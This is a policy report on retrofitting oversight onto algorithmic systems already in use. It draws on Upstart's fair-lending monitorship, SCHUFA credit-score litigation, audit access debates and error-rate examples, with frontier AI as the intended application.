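# Adding oversight to algorithmic systems already in use: lessons from credit scoring, welfare and recommender systems for frontier AI

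## What it means to add oversight after a system is in use

Retrofitted oversight is testing, monitoring, duties to explain decisions, or powers of correction added to an algorithmic system after it is in use. Suppose a bank has scored loan applicants with the same software for six years. Its staff no longer judge applications by hand, its other programs need a score for each application, and it has already refused several thousand people. Then a customer sues, or a newspaper notices a pattern in the decisions. Somebody now has to find out how the software scores applicants, decide whether that is acceptable, and have it changed if it is not, while new applications keep arriving.

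The bank may well have bought the software from another company. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out how the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the two roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. One organisation can be both. When they are separate, the deployer deals with the people affected, while the provider usually holds the model, the training data and most of the records. Gizmodo quoted an official involved in listing the US government's AI systems as saying of outside vendors that "a lot of the time we don't know what they're doing".

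Four kinds of system show how widely the problem ranges.

A credit score is an estimate of how likely a person is to repay a debt. Lenders use it to approve or refuse applications and to set interest rates, and a separate company often calculates it.

A welfare risk score ranks people who receive benefits by how likely their claims are to contain an error or fraud. Caseworkers then investigate the people ranked near the top, so a mistake affects someone who has little money to cope with it.

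Recommender systems choose and rank what each user of a platform sees, such as posts and videos. They make so many small choices that a user rarely has a single decision to appeal, and platforms adjust the systems constantly.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model becomes an embedded model when a deployer's software, staff or procedures come to depend on it. A change by its provider can then affect many deployers at once, including some whose use of the model the provider knows little about.

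### Checking before release and checking afterwards

The alternative to a retrofit is to examine a system before anyone relies on it. Medical device manufacturers have long done this. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes the design history file, in which American manufacturers must keep evidence of each stage of a device's development, including reviews, tests, changes and known hazards. The AI Act has similar requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that public bodies, and private companies that score people for credit or insurance, must assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must record the system's purpose, the people affected, the risks, and what they will do if the risks materialise. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment to show that they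 meet the law's requirements, which most providers carry out themselves.

When a product is checked before release, it stays off the market unless the applicant can show that it is acceptable, and nobody loses a service if it is refused. Once a system is in use, it keeps running unless someone intervenes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption determines who has to produce the evidence. When oversight is added later, the presumption tends to favour the system, if only because it is already in use.

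Early checks also have a weakness, which Genus and Stirling (2018) discuss in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that while a technology is young enough to steer, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it, but that once the harms are known, control "has become costly and slow". His remedies included keeping alternatives available, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. For example, a bank that had kept a few loan officers in practice would spend much less on adding oversight later.

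The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from use so that they can spot any need for correction. The provider of a new product can plan this monitoring from the start, so it is not a retrofit. For a score that has been running since 2010, the same duty is a retrofit, unless the law has a legacy clause that exempts systems already in use or gives them longer to comply.

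### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs to know that the system exists, and needs access to it, a standard to judge it by, and the power to get it changed. All four are harder to obtain once the system is in use.

Large organisations can fail to keep track of the systems they use. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, first reported its uses of AI in August 2022. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 43 uses that had begun before that date were added to the agency's internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Two of the uses in the inventory date back to 2008. The inventory omitted several AI tools that the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The delay was partly due to changing definitions. Government guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however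 simple, in 2023 and dropped that rule in 2024.

The Small Business Administration sometimes used machine learning to help pick out pandemic loan files for review, GAO reported in 2025. Yet its officials told the auditors that "they have never had any AI use cases", as quoted by MeriTalk. A later GAO review, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, found that the agency had not consistently reported an AI inventory, which the law requires every year. FedScoop reported that the agency complied only in spring 2026, about five years after it deployed the loan tool, which it has since discontinued. In the Australian state of New South Wales, all ten agencies that auditors examined in 2026 kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

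Access depends heavily on records, and records are hard to create after the fact. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about the system, such as its test results, training data and the reasons for commissioning it. If nobody switched on logging in 2019, an order issued in 2026 cannot produce logs of the 2019 decisions. Adding logging late also causes problems, because staff change how they work once they know what the records capture, and some look for ways around them. Chappidi and colleagues found signs of such resistance in a survey of 100 practitioners.

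Where records do exist, the owner may be entitled to withhold them. Raji and colleagues point out that companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Cen and Alur cite California's privacy law, whose section on risk assessments states that it does not require a business to divulge trade secrets. The system may also change. An audit describes the version that the auditor tested, and the provider may have replaced it by the time the report comes out. The AI Act addresses this with the term "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system never had an original assessment, there is no such baseline for judging later changes.

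An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard, by someone who does not run the system. Adding oversight late does its least visible damage to that standard. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, found standards ranging from loosely worded AI principles to exact numerical thresholds. If the operator promised nothing specific at launch, the auditor has to pick a standard afterwards, and the operator can dispute the choice.

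One natural standard is whether the system does better than whatever came before it. Applying that standard requires a measurement from before, or at least people still willing to work the old way. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble finding such people when it tried to repeat a trial of AI coding tools. In early 2025 it had found that the tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The repeat began that August with 57 programmers, and again assigned tasks at random to be done with or without AI. An increasing share of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to give up the tools, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they would hate to do without AI. The new estimate for the returning programmers was an 18% speed-up, with a range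 from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR called its data very weak evidence for the size of any gain. The trial measured productivity and involved no regulator, but its comparison group began to shrink within months, and oversight added to a system already in use faces the same obstacle.

Overseers also need the power to have the system changed. A court order, a regulator's fine or a customer's threat to leave can provide it, but each is weaker once people depend on the system, because switching it off would hurt people who did nothing wrong. A study cited in GAO's review of small-business contracting suggested that public agencies that rely too heavily on AI could lose the knowledge and skills of their staff, who are the obvious replacement if the system is switched off.

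The evidence on how often systems change is mixed. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) coded public reports of 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026, largely by keyword search. They found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents, mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. That category includes both brief pauses and permanent withdrawals. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit papers, as well as audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that effects such as recalls, redesigns and bans were fairly uncommon. The two results are compatible, since an incident usually enters a public database because it has already caused trouble, whereas an academic audit may never reach anyone with the authority to act.

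### Inside access and outside testing

How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. An auditor with inside access can see the model, its data or its records, while one testing from outside can only feed the system inputs or collect its outputs, as an ordinary user could. Cen and Alur compare outside testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's internal numbers to also being able to inspect every component.

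An auditor can test a system by submitting inputs and examining the outputs. For example, the auditor might submit two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode and compare the answers. The results show how the system in use behaves, whereas the same training data or design documents could have led to any of several models that behave differently. The auditor can also test situations that have not yet arisen, and can repeat the test on next year's version if the inputs and outputs keep the same form. For these reasons, Cen and Alur consider the ability to query the system the minimum access that any auditor should have.

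*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of auditing a system through queries alone. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but cannot show that none exists without further assumptions. Queries also reveal little about the cause of a failure, so developers may fix only the examples the auditor found. A developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the fault. Auditors with inside access can search for failures far more efficiently and trace a problem to a dataset or a design decision.

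Facebook's news feed shows why it matters to know what causes a system's behavior. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 the company gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" in ranking posts. Its data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider who had collected enough feeds might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but the information about how reactions were weighted was in the company's records.

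Even with inside access, no one can yet read a modern neural network well enough to predict its behaviour, whereas a credit score that adds up twenty weighted facts is nearly transparent to anyone allowed to see the weights. Companies also worry that inside access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model.

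The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that outside tests cannot establish what the developers intended, and much of US law takes intent into account. They want a method cheap enough to apply repeatedly to many systems, while Casper and colleagues want strong assurance about one. Retrofitting oversight adds a further difficulty, because outsiders cannot test every system on their own. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but running an imaginary claimant through a city welfare office's risk model requires the office's cooperation or a legal order.

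### Two kinds of error

Much of what an auditor looks for falls into two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case the system flags even though the thing it is meant to detect is absent. A false negative is a case it misses even though that thing is present. The invented numbers below describe a welfare risk score applied to 1,000 people.

| Invented example | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
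|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 30 | 70 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The score classifies 910 people correctly, or 91%, but a system that flagged nobody would be correct for 95%. Seven in ten of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong. Flagging more people would catch some of the 20 missed cases but add to the 70 false alarms, and no calculation can determine how many false alarms to accept for each error caught.

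The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 190 of the 950 correct claims come from a minority group, and that these include 40 of the 70 false positives. The score then wrongly flags 21% of the minority's correct claims and about 4% of everyone else's. To discover this, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and the operator may never have collected that information. Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software do not let auditors infer race or sex, so people who did not state theirs are left out of that part of the calculation.

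An overseer who starts after the system is in use can see only part of this table. Caseworkers investigated the 100 flagged people, so their files show the 30 and the 70. Nobody checked the other 900, so the 20 missed errors among them are unrecorded. Checking 100 of the unflagged people at random would find about two errors, too few for a firm estimate. Lenders lack data on the opposite group, the people they turned down, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

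### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can study retrofitted oversight closely only where records show what the system was doing, what the overseer asked for and what happened next. Court judgments, monitors' reports and official inquiries provide such records for the American lender Upstart, the German credit bureau SCHUFA, Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam, and Meta's housing advertisements. Audits of large platforms under EU law cover recommender systems, and documents from AI companies and governments cover several frontier models. The cases differ in who oversaw the system and how much the overseer could see, which allows some comparison.

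These cases are not a fair sample of algorithmic systems, because publicly known cases lean towards systems that drew complaints. Mumtaz and colleagues describe their 480 incidents as publicly visible failures, not a census. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators brought 456 of them to light, and the operators' own monitoring found only 24. Faults that operators found and quietly repaired are probably under-represented, which makes operators look worse than they are. Harm that nobody has noticed is also missing, which has the opposite effect.

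## Upstart: an independent monitor inside a working lending model, 2020–2024

Upstart, an American company, opened an online lending platform in 2014. Its partner banks make the loans, and its model determines who qualifies and at what interest rate, so Upstart is the provider and the banks are the deployers. The model uses information about an applicant's education as well as ordinary credit records. Upstart said it aimed to serve people with short credit histories. By 2017 the platform had handled more than 80,000 loans worth over $1 billion.

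### The complaint and the agreement

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns for people with student debt, published the results of an outside test of Upstart's website. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the test. It is the first of four public reports under that title by Relman Colfax, the civil rights law firm that became the monitor. The Center requested quotes for a $30,000 loan to an imaginary 24-year-old New Yorker and varied the university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

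Upstart replied that the Center had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, and that changes to the model and to the credit report behind the quotes during that time explained about half of the differences. The Center disagreed, and Relman Colfax took no side. Outside testers can do little to rebut such an objection because they cannot see when the model changes.

Questions from Democratic senators revealed that Upstart was sorting about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their students' average admission test scores, and that more than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the lower half. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organisation, wrote to the company that July. Upstart then dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that the average for colleges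 where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group equalled the average for the rest. Upstart made these changes before the monitor ran any tests, and the monitor did not measure their effect, so its results cannot show whether the original complaint was right.

The three organisations signed the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) in December 2020. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the monitor's work, and the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart would supply the data and documents that the tests required, but could withhold source code and details of its algorithms unless the monitor judged them reasonably necessary. All parties could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final word. Public reports could not include Upstart's specific test results.

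Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two organisations promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and then sue, but they could not go to court to make Upstart comply.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, also oversaw Upstart. It had given the company a "no-action letter", a promise not to pursue it for discrimination arising from the model. The version issued the day before the contract took effect (CFPB, 2020) required Upstart to announce significant model changes in advance, test for bias and research less discriminatory models. In April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add many new variables. The bureau wanted time to study them, but Upstart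 asked to give up the letter instead. The CFPB agreed, explaining that this left the company free to change its model without waiting for a review.

### Testing for proxies

American lending law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group, even unintentionally, when the rule serves no legitimate need or a less harmful rule would serve that need as well.

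A lender that used race as an input would commit disparate treatment. Using a close proxy for race would generally be disparate treatment too. A close proxy is an input that improves the model's predictions only or mostly because it correlates with race. Small-area geography is a common example because American neighbourhoods are so segregated.

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no record of race, so the monitor used Upstart's estimates, which combine surnames with where people live. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half in each group. Upstart estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth.

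The monitor then tested how well Upstart's inputs could predict each characteristic. It compared two simple models that used all of the inputs with a baseline of random guesses made in proportion to each group's share of borrowers. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a prediction of group membership is right with the share of the group's members correctly identified. The figures for race and national origin come from Relman Colfax's second report (2021), and those for sex and age from its third (2022).

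| Characteristic predicted | Guessing from group shares | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter, though it did not say how large a gain would have mattered. No single input stood out as a predictor of either. Some inputs clearly predicted age, as one would expect, because many credit records measure how long something has lasted. The monitor therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, each time with and without those inputs. An input that only separated old from young would not improve accuracy within either group. Removing the inputs reduced accuracy slightly, but by more than chance would explain, so they also carried other information.

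The monitor concluded that no individual input was likely to be acting as a close proxy. It could not rule proxies out, because a machine-learning model combines its inputs internally, and the test could not examine those combinations, which may reveal race even when no single input does. For race, the monitor also worked mostly from generic labels instead of the inputs' real names, so it had little chance of spotting a suspicious input by reading the list.

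### Measuring the approval gap

A model without proxies can still have a disparate impact. For approvals, the monitor measured this with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the model approves 500 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants. The approval rates are 50% and 42%, so the ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. The monitor looked for an alternative model whenever a ratio fell below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. In this example, 30 more approvals of Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.90.

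Employment regulators have long used a looser rule of thumb of 0.80, which the invented lender would pass. Relman Colfax argued for the stricter number because an employer can seldom predict what a different hiring test would do, whereas a credit modeller can build a different model and measure its effects the same week. The threshold also stops small changes from blocking large ones. Without it, a new model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 might be marked down for lowering the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

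The monitor chose not to adjust the ratio for applicants' creditworthiness, because doing so would assume that no criteria are better than the ordinary credit criteria. Since those criteria can produce a gap, a low ratio was a reason to investigate, not proof that anyone had broken the law. The monitor had often seen such gaps in other lenders' models.

In the first quarter of 2021, the approval ratio under Upstart's model fell below 0.90 only for Black applicants. The monitor found the same in the third quarter, and so did Upstart in the figures it reported for the first quarter of 2022. Women had a smaller gap throughout, and Hispanic applicants had one by 2022. Because the contract kept specific results private, the public knows that the ratio for Black applicants was under 0.90 but not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The monitor used a large partner bank with the highest interest-rate ceiling,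 and a stricter bank would tend to refuse more people and show a wider approval gap.

Interest rates differed between groups too, though by less than the monitor's threshold for further investigation. When the monitorship ended, an Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed the model "does not lead to pricing disparities", which overstates that finding.

Upstart had been testing its own model for years. In 2019 the CFPB reported the company's conclusion that its tests had found no disparities requiring further analysis under the plan agreed with the bureau. But when the monitor applied its own thresholds to Upstart's internal results for early 2021, those results also showed the gap for Black applicants. Upstart could have seen the problem in figures it already had. At this stage, the monitor contributed a standard under which the gap counted as a problem.

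### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Once there is a gap, the next legal question is whether the model serves a legitimate business need. Upstart's model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, since both affect what a loan earns. The monitor thought a court would probably accept this as legitimate. It assumed, without examining the question, that Upstart could prove its model was necessary.

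The remaining question was whether there was a less discriminatory alternative, a model that would serve the same need with a smaller gap between groups. The monitor retrained the model on many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, retuning the settings each time, and recorded each candidate's accuracy and gap. It had estimates of applicants' race during the search, but the models did not use race as an input. The monitor started with a copy of the model built for this purpose, and Upstart then retrained the promising candidates on its own systems. According to Relman Colfax's fourth and final report (2024), arrangements like this, meant to protect trade secrets, made the tests much slower than a company's own.

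The monitor would also reject an alternative that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90, worsened a gap that was already serious, or predicted risk noticeably less well for another group.

Two candidates stood out in the third report, which scored accuracy in points of error, so that lower is better.

| Compared with the baseline model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
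| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with every tested group at 0.90 or above |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so its direct income would have risen under either model. The banks and investors would have borne the cost, and might in time have taken their money elsewhere. The profit estimates assume that the baseline model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which the monitor knew was false. Model 2 was practically indistinguishable from the baseline at predicting default alone.

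The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Model 2 was an alternative to a version the company no longer used. By then it was September 2022, about 21 months after the contract. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to its current model and to each future update.

### How much accuracy can an alternative lose?

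The contract called for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" but gave no figure for how much predictiveness could be lost. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on what the phrase required. By contrast, Meta later accepted numerical fairness metrics for its housing advertisements.

Both began with the same procedure. Upstart divides its past loans at random into equal parts, say five. It trains the model on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats until it has measured the error on every part. The errors differ because some parts happen to contain more loans that are hard to predict.

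The monitor used the variation in the baseline's error to calculate that the baseline's average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way. It called this range, which covered roughly 68% of likely outcomes, the "uncertainty interval". If an alternative's average error fell inside the interval, the monitor would treat the two models as equally good for business purposes. Upstart instead subtracted one model's error from the other's on each part and tested whether the average difference was distinguishable from zero.

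With invented numbers, the same alternative can pass the monitor's test and fail Upstart's.

| Part of the data | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The baseline errors have a standard deviation of about 22. Dividing by the square root of five gives an uncertainty of 10 points in their average, so the monitor's interval runs from 490 to 510. The alternative averages 505, so it passes the monitor's test. But its error is higher than the baseline's on all five parts, by almost the same amount each time. The average difference of 5 has an uncertainty of only about 0.3, so the alternative fails Upstart's test, which shows it is clearly less accurate.

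Upstart's argument is stronger on purely statistical grounds. A part with many unpredictable loans raises both models' errors, and subtracting one error from the other removes that shared noise, which is no guide to which model is better. Upstart also argued that it differs from a bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Its position was fairly consistent with its practice. It normally updates its model for an average gain of as little as one point, so it could say that it treats differences much smaller than 4.8 points as important.

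The monitor replied that a real difference in error may not matter in practice. Upstart deploys its model knowing that the error may be 10 points higher than expected, and evidently considers that good enough. In one experiment, the monitor trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it outperformed the baseline on two of the five parts. The monitor was cautious about this result because it had used data from the later period to help choose which inputs to remove.

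The monitor, Relman Colfax, had a stronger legal argument. The official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, asked whether a need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, and "as well" need not mean identically. Some lenders accept larger losses when they test their own models, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy. Developers also tune a baseline model to score as well as possible on one measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". The monitor still conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

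Neither test measures business need directly. The monitor's interval widens when a lender has fewer loans or noisier results, so it would allow larger losses in a model that its owner understands less well. The width also depends on the procedure. When the monitor used 15 measurements instead of five, it estimated a width closer to 5 points, which it considered too narrow, and Model 2 would only just have fallen within the interval. Upstart's comparison has the opposite fault, because with enough loans it can reject an alternative over a difference too small for any investor to notice.

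The data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and the applicants had accepted, so neither side's test could reward a candidate model for approving people whom Upstart's model had wrongly refused. A check on loans from 2017 and early 2018 suggested that the baseline, Model 2 and Model 4 all predicted too many defaults, though Model 4 predicted the fewest. The estimated losses to banks and investors may therefore be too high, because they leave out income from people whom the models would refuse but who would have repaid. The monitor saw no realistic way to simulate those loans.

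### What Upstart adopted and what it refused

Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Upstart's response |
|---|---|
| Check inputs for close proxies | Adopted a method modelled on the monitor's |
| Blur inputs that give away older applicants' ages | Wrote down its existing policy, then strengthened it |
| Search for alternatives when a ratio is below 0.90 | Adopted |
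| Protect other groups when choosing an alternative | Adopted |
| Use the more effective search method whenever a ratio is below 0.90 | Planned its newer method for approval gaps only below 0.80, citing cost |
| Accept an alternative whose error is within the uncertainty interval | Refused |

The refusal affects the value of the rest, because it determines whether a search ever leads to a different model. Upstart said its own approach could reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the company's head of government affairs said its measures "achieve the same fairness objectives" as those recommended. The public record contains no before-and-after approval ratios to check this against.

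Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, a kind of lending that US rules allowed for disadvantaged groups. Participating banks would have offered lower rates to applicants from certain census tracts. The monitor and the two organisations declined to help design or endorse it. The program would have helped some borrowers without changing the standard for judging alternatives.

The monitorship ended in March 2024. The original plan was for seven periodic reports, one every four months, but the monitor published three. In the last one, the monitor asked federal regulators to say which testing methods they expected and when a lender must adopt an alternative.

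### Disparate impact in US lending rules in late 2026

Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, in line with other agencies. The CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, and has since rewritten the regulation. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) says the bureau eliminated or narrowed three longstanding protections. Rouzer wrote it for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group in a suit they filed over the change on October 29. Theirs is the second suit challenging it (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair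 Lending Rules*).

In June the bureau withdrew its guidance on special purpose credit programs (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026), calling it "now outdated" after the rule change (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). These programs, which Upstart had proposed as a substitute for a fairer model, have therefore lost official support as well.

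An agency cannot repeal the statutes behind these rules. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that act covers loans connected with homes. Upstart's no-action letter concerned unsecured personal loans, which fall under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Claimants under that act have relied on lower-court decisions and on Regulation B. Some states have their own credit discrimination laws, which the monitor did not consider.

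The monitor had no power to order Upstart to do anything. It based its case for Model 2 on "a likelihood that a court would find" the alternative good enough. In 2022 a lender also had to consider what a federal examiner might think, but that is now a much smaller concern. A private plaintiff could still sue, but would have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Finding one for Upstart's model took a law firm and two specialist consultancies most of two years, with inside access that the company had agreed to give.

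## SCHUFA: courts require explanations from an established credit score

Much of the pressure on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, came from individuals who asked how it had scored them and sued over the answers. Unlike Upstart, SCHUFA had no contract that opened its model to a monitor.

SCHUFA is a private company that says it holds data on about 68 million people, almost every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations. More than 10,000 companies, including banks and mobile phone providers, supply the data (Logan, *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*). SCHUFA calculates the scores it gives its customers by placing each person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has.

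People in Germany need a recent credit report to rent a flat, open a bank account, borrow money or buy a car on finance. They may also be scored without knowing it. *Die Prüfung kam vor der Frage* (2026), a post on a German technology blog, describes online shops that query a credit bureau before the customer has chosen how to pay, then show customers with a poor result no option to pay by invoice or in instalments.

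### Nobody to explain a refusal

A woman known in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally receive the number without the calculation.

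Here SCHUFA is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people subject to a fully automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". It made no exception for scores already in use, whereas the EU AI Act treats some existing systems more leniently. But if SCHUFA only helped to prepare the decision, it did not owe OQ this information, and the lender that did owe it did not have it. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, compares the applicant to a ping-pong ball.

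OQ complained to Hesse's state data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, saying it was not established that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 it referred the legal question to the EU's highest court, which answered more than five years after her original complaint.

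### OpenSCHUFA: studying the score from donated data

In 2018, two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, tried another approach with a project called OpenSCHUFA. They asked members of the public to request the free copy of their data that SCHUFA must provide by law, and to upload it. Upstart's critics later used an invented applicant, but the groups could not do this because SCHUFA scores real people from records it already holds. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the donated records.

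They found that SCHUFA rated some people with no missed payments on file as a raised risk. They also found that companies used several versions of the score, which could give the same person different ratings. Donated records are good evidence for findings like these because a few clear examples are enough to show that such cases exist.

They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. The volunteers were not a random sample, and people who suspected they had a bad score had more reason to take part. The records also did not give the weights. If younger volunteers had lower scores than older ones, SCHUFA might have been counting age itself or the length of their credit history, or the young people who volunteered might have had unusual finances.

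The journalists also could not tell whether a poor rating was a mistake, because the records did not show who later repaid. An auditor with inside access could have changed one entry in a record and run the model again, and could have compared old scores with whether borrowers repaid.

### When a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21) in December 2023. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decision-making apply when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

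Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, but it was unclear whether a score sent to a bank could be a decision when the bank then made its own. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. To establish that the score affected the applicant, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision by the bureau if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

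The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would not have the information to give one. Two companies could then easily get around the law by splitting a decision between them. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works.

It also meant that SCHUFA's scoring might be illegal. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The only German law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the section regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that SCHUFA would be breaching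 the prohibition without a valid law. SCHUFA carried on scoring, and the German parliament eventually replaced the section.

One weakness of the ruling is that the provider's duties depend on what the deployer does. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below a cut-off, while at the other a loan officer reads the whole file and often overrules the score. SCHUFA has made an automated decision in the first case and probably not in the second, but a rejected applicant sees only the refusal in both. The CJEU did not say how an applicant should prove which had happened.

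### What an explanation must contain

The court then considered what an explanation must contain in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the bureau later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not explained itself adequately. The bureau provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough.

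An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought CK needed the personal data used to score her, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer.

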